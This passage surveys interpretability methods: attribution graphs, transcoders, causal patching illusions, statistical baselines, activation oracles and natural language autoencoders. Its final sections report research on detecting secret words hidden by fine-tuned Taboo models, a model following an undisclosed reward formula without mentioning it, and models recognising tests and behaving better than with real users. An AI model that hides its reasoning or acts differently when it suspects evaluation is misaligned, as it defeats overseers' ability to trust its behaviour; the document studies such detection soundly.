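where A covers direct edges, A² covers routes of two steps, and so on. The default setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer. For one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes, compared with 137 at a setting of 90%.

In the graph for "36+59=", one route computes the last digit of the sum while others estimate its size. The researchers checked this by suppressing features in Haiku. With the features for the final 6 suppressed, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but ending the answer as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92, so the account is only roughly right.

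Features were hard to label even in arithmetic. One feature represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", but the usual example texts led the researchers to think it represented a sum ending in 5. That label would put the feature at the wrong step of the calculation.

Fixing the attention weights also leaves part of the computation out of the graph. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, its graph led back to a feature that marks the correct option. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer through attention. In the graph for a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the model's refusal.

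### A substitute can reach the same output by another route

On the prompt used to build it, the substitute's output always matches the original exactly, because the error nodes make up any difference. If a perceptron outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error node adds 3. The outputs would match however bad the transcoder was. Without error nodes, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, all of which the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

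Two scores measure how little a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score counts only complete routes from the prompt to the answer through readable features, while the completeness score gives partial credit for each node. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on two small models. But a substitute model with no errors would get perfect scores even if it worked differently from the original model.

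Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how training can produce such a substitute. The original network takes a list of numbers and makes each of them positive, using two units per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random lists, a transcoder learns these same units. Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the transcoder's training data. The original network has no special treatment of p and handles it with three separate units. The transcoder instead learned a feature that recognises p and outputs the whole answer at once:

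y = p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

It does this because the sparsity penalty makes one active feature cheaper than three. To see what this feature gets wrong, set λ = 1 and b = 2, and suppose no other feature is active:

| Input (first three numbers) | Original | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The substitute and the original network give the same outputs for p, but changing the first number affects all three of the substitute's outputs and only one of the original's. A graph for p would contain a single node for a memorised example, even though the original network has memorised nothing. An auditor using such a graph to check whether a model had memorised private data could wrongly conclude that it had.

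The proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. For the original network at p, only the entries that link each input to its own output are non-zero. The substitute's table also links each of the first three inputs to the other two outputs. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the tables,

‖J(original) − J(transcoder)‖²

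estimated cheaply by comparing how the two respond to small random changes. In the toy network, this removed the memorised feature, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the note as preliminary and points out that a transcoder might satisfy the penalty by manipulating its gradients with features that are barely active. A perfect match may not even be desirable for real models. If they store features in superposition, part of the Jacobian reflects overlap between features, which a readable substitute should leave out.

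### Skipped steps and unstable features

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a hand-built network with four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether exactly one of a and b is true, and does the same for c and d. The second layer combines the two results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. It had learned a first-layer feature for each of the four input combinations that make the final answer true, and these features wrote the answer directly. An ordinary transcoder, trained on each layer and unable to write to later ones, kept both steps.

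The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it applies to the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. A single feature that writes to N layers incurs about √N times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while N separate features incur about N times that penalty. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. This fits the explanation but is indirect evidence, because nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits. Writing to later layers also has a legitimate use, since models often carry the same concept through many layers and a cross-layer feature can represent it once instead of as a chain of copies.

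In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for transcoder features that correspond to something in the original model. Across 13 open transcoders, they found many features whose input and output directions closely follow a single neuron. These neuron features accounted for 58 to 83% of all feature activity in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models. They matched the original's Jacobian much better than other features did and were far more likely to reappear in a second training run. In a dictionary of a million features, about 91% of them had a close counterpart in the second run, compared with roughly 1% of the rest.

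Features that differ between training runs are poor evidence about the model, which stays the same. The Jacobian result is less decisive, given Olah's point about superposition. Some of the other features also detect things that neurons miss. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never was.

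Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried using only the most active neurons in place of transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that this worked worse, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same at first. But after they trained a small linear correction, the neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did. Transcoders still reconstructed the perceptrons' outputs more accurately, so some of what they capture apparently makes little difference to the model's predictions.

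### How many errors do interventions catch?

Defenders of attribution graphs can accept all this and reply that a graph is a hypothesis that researchers test on the original model. Graphs often pass these tests. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The predicted influence of one feature on another had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 36,000 interventions on the strongest edges of graphs for whole conversations. The effect almost always had the predicted sign, but predictions of its size got worse as conversations grew longer.

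Predictions also get worse across more layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects.

Some of these tests are also easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when the attention weights are fixed, an intervention on one feature is almost guaranteed to have the predicted effect on the next, because the experimenter adds or subtracts the same vector used to calculate the edge. Only effects further along the route really test the graph. In Olah's toy network, suppressing the memorised feature means subtracting p from the output, which falls from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0), as it would if the false account were true. Changing the first input on its own would show that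 the account is false.

A failed test can be hard to interpret too. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) finds that ablating most cross-layer features one at a time has no effect, because other features compensate. Ameisen and colleagues therefore usually changed groups of features together, often pushing them to negative values instead of zero, and used the range of layers where the effect was largest. These choices make real effects easier to detect, but they test the graph's predictions only coarsely.

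The most serious gap is nodes missing from the graph, since nobody thinks to intervene on them. The study of skipped steps includes a possible example from Gemma 2 2B, which completes a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". In the cross-layer graph, the model appeared to have simply memorised the text. A second graph, built from ordinary transcoders, also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were missing from the first. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. Changing the verb features therefore affects the answer, although this does not settle which graph is closer to the mechanism.

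## Can a causal experiment support a false account of the mechanism?

As in the software licence example, changing part of a model typically affects the answer in a way that more than one account of the mechanism predicts. Intervening still gives stronger evidence than observing, because it can rule out a common cause, such as an earlier layer that produces both a feature's activity and the model's refusals. But an intervention shows only the effect of that change, and the model may normally produce the behaviour through a different mechanism.

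### A patch that opens a new route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) presents a tiny network that shows how an intervention can mislead. For an input x, its three internal units (h1, h2, h3) have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is h3 + 2·h2. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is 0 on every input, so the output always equals x and comes entirely from h3. The unit h1 also holds x but has no effect on the output.

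Patching a direction replaces only the part of an activation that lies along it. If v is a direction of length 1, then

h patched = h + (v·h source − v·h) v

Suppose x is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and the experimenter patches the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run in which x is 5. The component along v is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 1 + 2·2 = 5, as if v carried x.

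| Copied from the run with x = 5 | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction v | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| h1 and h2, both in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |

Patching along v works because it turns a difference in h1 between the two runs into a change in h2, which can change the output. Neither unit both differs between the runs and can change the output.

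A removal test would not reveal the mistake. Setting the component along v to zero gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, as though the network depended on v. Copying h1 and h2 in full does reveal the mistake, because the output stays at 1 even though v lies entirely within those two units.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the Mary and John task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The multi-layer perceptron in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes little.

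The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in that perceptron and one in the residual stream after it. They then patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, as a share of the original preference. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

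| Patched | Perceptron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the perceptron, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that, like h1, cannot influence the output by itself, and patching everything has a slight opposite effect. There are many such parts because the perceptron has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random ones, which removed anything it had learned about names.

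This also helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on a single direction. Without the part of that direction that does not affect the perceptron's output, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible rise in the new answer's probability. Opening a new route does not make an edit faulty, since the aim is to change the model, but it makes the edit's success poor evidence about where the fact was stored.

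### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as ordinary discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They apply the test from the second row of the table above to h3, which both sides accept as the toy network's real route. The part of h3's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 would also count as an illusion under this test.

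The figure of 1.8 is correct only if this shorter direction keeps its length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5, so h3 passes, but so does v. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it, and the test reduces every candidate to that direction. It therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the perceptron writes 768 numbers.

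Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. Patching the perceptron's direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they got about the same figure when they repeated the experiment. Patching in the residual stream changed it in 70%. They conclude that DAS failed to find anything in the perceptron. They also point out that a fall in preference can look large when nothing important has changed. If a model's probability for the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, its preference has halved, but its answer is the same. GPT-2, however, normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that halving so strong a preference matters, because several components usually contribute to the same task and three such effects together would change the answer.

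The two groups also have different criteria for a real mechanism. Wu and colleagues judge an account by how well it predicts the outputs when matching activations are swapped, and they allow that a network can satisfy more than one account. Makelov and colleagues require that the part of a direction that varies with the concept also be the part that affects the output, and that the result fit other evidence about the component. They admit that they have no general definition of the true mechanism. One could redraw the toy network's axes so that v becomes a natural unit and h3 does not, so their criterion depends on treating the division into components such as perceptrons and attention heads as meaningful.

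In the toy network, the choice between these criteria matters only for some uses. The belief that v carries x is safe for someone who patches only v, but it would mislead someone who wants to stop x from reaching the output, because the network still outputs x when holding h2 at 0 disables the route through v.

The problem can occur in more than one kind of layer. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that linear searches can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible search, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Even so, the model might still contain the real variable, stored in a non-linear form. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which later computation at that token has to pass through,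 and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

### Many accounts of one small network

Another problem is that several accounts can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every account of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then combine the results.

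The researchers first searched for circuits by running each possible part of the network alone, with everything else removed. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logical steps consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit.

They also tried the opposite approach, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions matched it. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each. An experimenter who had tested just one of the algorithms would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to suspect that the other could also achieve one.

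Both counts grew quickly with the size of the network. Going from two to five units per hidden layer raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions, which fits the idea that spare capacity allows alternatives. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

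These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since many circuits may differ by only one or two connections. Reproducing an answer on noisy versions of four possible inputs is also a weak test of a circuit. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed a test of internal structure. Choosing the simplest account did not resolve the disagreement, and Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject a quite different account just because it has one more unit.

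Nobody knows whether language models allow as many accounts, because nobody can search them exhaustively. A user also may not need a unique account. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a model predict the same result for every change a user might make, choosing between them has no practical value. But two accounts can predict the same results for every experiment so far and different results for the next one. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

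### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Searching for an algorithm in a network requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. DAS uses a linear map, which amounts to rotating the axes before swapping values, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

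1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the map can identify the inputs from their activations, because each input produces a distinct activation. It can then send each swapped combination to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, so the map performs the computation that the account attributes to the network.

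Experiments showed that such maps can be learned in practice, even when the fifth assumption fails. They used a version of the Mary and John task and an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. When a reversible neural network replaced the linear map, Pythia language models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, although they could not do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training.

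Flexible maps sometimes failed. In another task, where a small network compared two pairs of items, one of three proposed algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps. Accuracy was also low when the language models' test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Testing on new names is therefore a practical way to detect a map that performs the computation itself rather than finding it in the model.

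Sutter and colleagues also discuss allowing only linear maps. On the Mary and John task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. But a linear map is appropriate only if the model stores the variable linearly, and evidence is growing that models store some variables in other ways. Researchers who relax the restriction have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues offer no principled rule for doing so.

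Linearity isn't a sufficient safeguard either, since the misleading direction in the toy network is linear. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions may not establish which part of the network represents which variable.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small regions of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed related to the task. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise produce about 50 false positives.

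*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result from the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through it and found components of its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A standard correction would remove these correlations. A simple classifier trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this kind of result can survive a correction because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. Sentiment can therefore be read from the activations even though the network has learned nothing about it.

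Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that features from a transformer with random weights can score as well on automatic tests of their labels as features from a trained one. The labels may still be accurate, since a feature of a random network might be active on exactly the text its label describes, perhaps because it responds to a particular word. But such a label would not be evidence of anything the model had learned to compute. A readable feature can result mostly from the input, like the heat maps that persisted after a classifier's weights were randomised.

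*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which experiments the explanation should predict, which kinds of explanation they are considering, and how they measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over experiments of the gap between e's prediction and the network's response

If the experiments are swaps and the gap is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L, where L is the error. If several explanations share the lowest error, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method returned.

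In the toy network, the account "v carries x" has an error of 0 if the only experiments are swaps along v. Adding the experiment that copies h1 and h2 in full raises its error, because the account predicts an output of 5 but the network gives 1. When a model has several routes to the same output, the proposal's main remedy is to use more varied interventions. For methods that only observe activations, the main remedy is to restrict the explanations considered, for example by limiting the complexity of a classifier.

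The proposal also requires a comparison with networks that lack the supposed mechanism. The simplest has the same design and random weights. Others randomise a single block of layers, which helps to show which part the result depends on, or use a partly trained copy, which helps to show when in training the result appears. If there were no real difference, the real network's result would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of beating those from 20 randomised networks. For classifiers that read activations, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

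Outperforming a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. A trained network differs from a random one in almost every respect, so a result can pass the test and still support the wrong mechanism. Researchers could also choose experiments that favour their preferred explanation, though they would have to report the choice.

According to the paper, these precautions matter even to someone who cares only about usefulness, because a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no baseline or measure of uncertainty. A steering method may seem to help on 20 prompts only by chance. The precautions make less sense for exploratory work, where researchers are looking for hypotheses and have not yet claimed that any are true.

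### Effects that hold only on average

Researchers score most interventions by their average effect over many prompts, which can hide cases where the effect is absent or reversed. If steering raises a score by 10 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 10 on another 30, the average effect is +4 points. The account "steering raises the score" then looks correct but is false for 30 of the 100 prompts.

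*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two real cases. In one, researchers steered a model on questions about gun rights. The average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly with the steering strength, but steering had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of the questions. In the other, a sparse-autoencoder feature appeared important for the Mary and John task as a whole, but it was involved only in sentences where the repeated name came first.

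The note recommends reporting the variation between prompts along with the average. Explaining the variation is harder, because a researcher who divides the prompts in enough ways will eventually find a division that seems to account for it. This repeats the mistake of the salmon study, so any such division needs testing on new prompts. High variation does not prove an account wrong, since an intervention can work the same way on every prompt but have more room to change some answers than others.

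The choice of prompts can hide exceptions even when the effect is uniform. Lee and colleagues describe a "refusal" feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. In an invented example, a translation model has a neuron that makes it choose masculine words, and every man in the test sentences is a doctor. The neuron could respond to doctors, which would suggest the model is biased, or to men, which would not. Every intervention on those sentences fits both accounts, however consistent its effect. Only sentences about women who are doctors, or men who are not, can show which account is right.

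Averages are particularly unhelpful for investigating a single incident. Even if removing a feature prevents harmful answers in 80% of tests, the feature may have played no part in the answer under investigation. The investigator has to remove the feature on the prompt that produced that answer, and check whether other changes would have prevented it just as well.

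## When a language model puts activations into words, what is it describing?

An investigator studying a single answer may not know which feature to remove. Activation verbalizers let them start without a hypothesis, by taking an activation from one point in one run and describing it in English. The verbalizer might describe something that the model under study (the target) represents. But it could also infer the prompt from the activation and describe that, or use facts from its own training. A reader usually can't tell from the wording which of these happened.

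### From patched prompts to activation oracles

The simplest verbalizers need no extra training. With Patchscopes and SelfIE, researchers run the target model on a text and copy the activation of the last token. They then paste it into a second run, usually of the same model, on a prompt such as "The name of the city is". If the activation represents Seattle, the model should continue with "Seattle".

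Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer on questions about activations whose answers the researchers already know. For example, if a system prompt tells an assistant to talk like a pirate, the verbalizer receives activations from the conversation and has to answer a question about the assistant's tone.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about the text, and the task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The resulting activation oracle accepts any question. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, and after the second layer the target's activation v is added to the oracle's own activation h at that token:

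h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, so the oracle can read activations from any layer, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that the released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invented details when pushed to be specific. Some of the poor results may be due to how researchers read the answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle's answers were at chance, right 50% of the time. But the relative probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" distinguished sycophantic cases from the others with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

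### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Oracles can learn only from questions whose answers someone knows. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, avoid this limit by using the activation itself to score each description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two modified copies of the target. The verbalizer (AV) receives an activation h in place of one word of a fixed prompt, and writes a description z. The reconstructor (AR) is a copy cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads only the description and outputs a vector. Training makes the following quantity small:

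L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when it finds an activation where it expects a word. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one up to the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
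2. **Joint training.** The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring its output closer to the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as its reward, so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

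The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, its FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

L does not reward a description for being true or even readable. Gibberish would score as well if the reconstructor could decode it, and some early runs without a warm start degenerated into garbled text while their FVE rose. Copying the prompt would also work, and NLAs sometimes quote it, but they often can't quote all of it because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and many training texts are longer.

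The finished NLAs do not seem to rely on a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor depends mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. This makes the descriptions readable, but they can still be false.

### The prompt and the verbalizer's own knowledge

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared two of the older methods, LIT and Patchscopes, with a text-only baseline on questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The baseline was the same language model, which saw the original text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3.1, the baseline and LIT both averaged 0.64 across six kinds of fact. Patchscopes averaged only 0.38, although it made one attempt per layer and got credit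 if any of them contained the answer. On a second model, Ministral, the baseline beat both methods.

They then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on this reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the tasks. A verbalizer could therefore have passed the tests by recovering the prompt and answering from it.

These results show that the benchmark was a poor one, since it never required anything from inside the target. To find out whose knowledge the verbalizers report, Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's attributes fitted stereotypes about the name. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used made-up names and answers. The verbalizer had not seen the biographies. These are the shares of correct answers about a person's country:

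| Method | Stereotyped | Shuffled | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| LIT | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

LIT does well only where guessing from the name would also work. When it was given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones. The answers apparently came from LIT's own associations with the names.

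The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on facts about made-up people that the target had never been trained on. LIT still gave the answers from the verbalizer's training for 12 to 45% of questions, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches were probably lucky guesses, but only the verbalizer had learned what the possible answers were.

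A verbalizer may also fail because the knowledge is hard for any method to read from the activations. In a related version of the test, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations averaged only 25%. Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version and gave the target only a sentence stating the person's name. On open models, their oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles answered 35% correctly. Better training therefore helps a verbalizer extract knowledge that is not in the prompt, though most of the answers were still wrong.

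Further evidence comes from models fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which they give hints about a secret word such as "moon" but never say it. Activation oracles named the word in 21% of cases from prompts that did not reveal it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test of NLAs trained on the original models and applied unchanged to twelve Taboo versions. The NLAs' descriptions stated the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions. The verbalizer cannot have copied a word that was never written, but it might sometimes have guessed it from hints earlier in the text.

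*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to describe the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. Subtracting the original model's activations should cancel much of what comes from the text alone, so text inversion is a less likely explanation.

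Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a text-only comparison without secrets or fine-tuning. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased each question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The activations apparently held information that Qwen did not use when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model can infer these things from the text. A verbalizer with extra training might therefore recover the text from the activations and draw better inferences from it than Qwen does. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a description can add something to what the same model gets from the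 prompt.

### Editing a description and steering with the difference

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions are connected to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally rhymes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, with matching changes such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered with the difference:

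Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The vector may have just promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment makes such an explanation less likely. Its system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula, then steered at that one token. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.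 The edit added no word that the model could repeat as its answer. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the model's behaviour on this prompt brittle, so the result may not extend far beyond it.

They take this as evidence that the description captures a belief the model holds before choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, that the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The state could then be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since all three would respond to the steering in the same way.

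The steering experiments show that the reconstructor turns words into directions that the model responds to sensibly. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true of the original activation. The direction of Δ depends only on the two pieces of text, not on the original activation, so the same edit to a description written by hand might have worked as well. Editing the NLA's description of an unrelated activation in the same way would show how much the original activation mattered.

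Some descriptions have independent support. In the same study, an attribution graph backed up the NLA's explanation of why Opus 4.6 had ignored a tool's wrong answer. After descriptions suggested why the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, researchers found faulty training data.

### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Developers especially want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it may then behave better than it would with real users. Because nobody can observe this belief directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether NLA descriptions mention testing more often when the belief should be stronger.

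For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a language model grade the 50 descriptions. If any description indicated that the model saw the situation as a test, the whole transcript counted as aware. This rule is sensitive to rare errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts with no awareness in them. Real use provides some check on this, since two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

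The researchers then varied the conditions in three ways:

| Change | Effect on awareness as measured by the NLA |
|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, including 7 where the model never mentioned being tested |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic | Equal or lower on all eleven tests, though several differences were within the noise |

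The measure moved as predicted each time, so something in the activations or the recovered text tracks the difference between tests and real use. It is less clear that this is a belief. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes in the same way.

Text inversion is a problem here too. The verbalizer, which began as a copy of Opus 4.6, sometimes named the benchmark a question came from. It may itself have recognised the question after recovering part of it from the activation, whether or not the target had recognised it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than it would be for a model that reads the whole transcript, because the verbalizer sees only one activation. Steering does not rule it out, because it adds a "test" direction to every layer, including the one the verbalizer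 reads, and the verbalizer may just be naming what the experimenter added.

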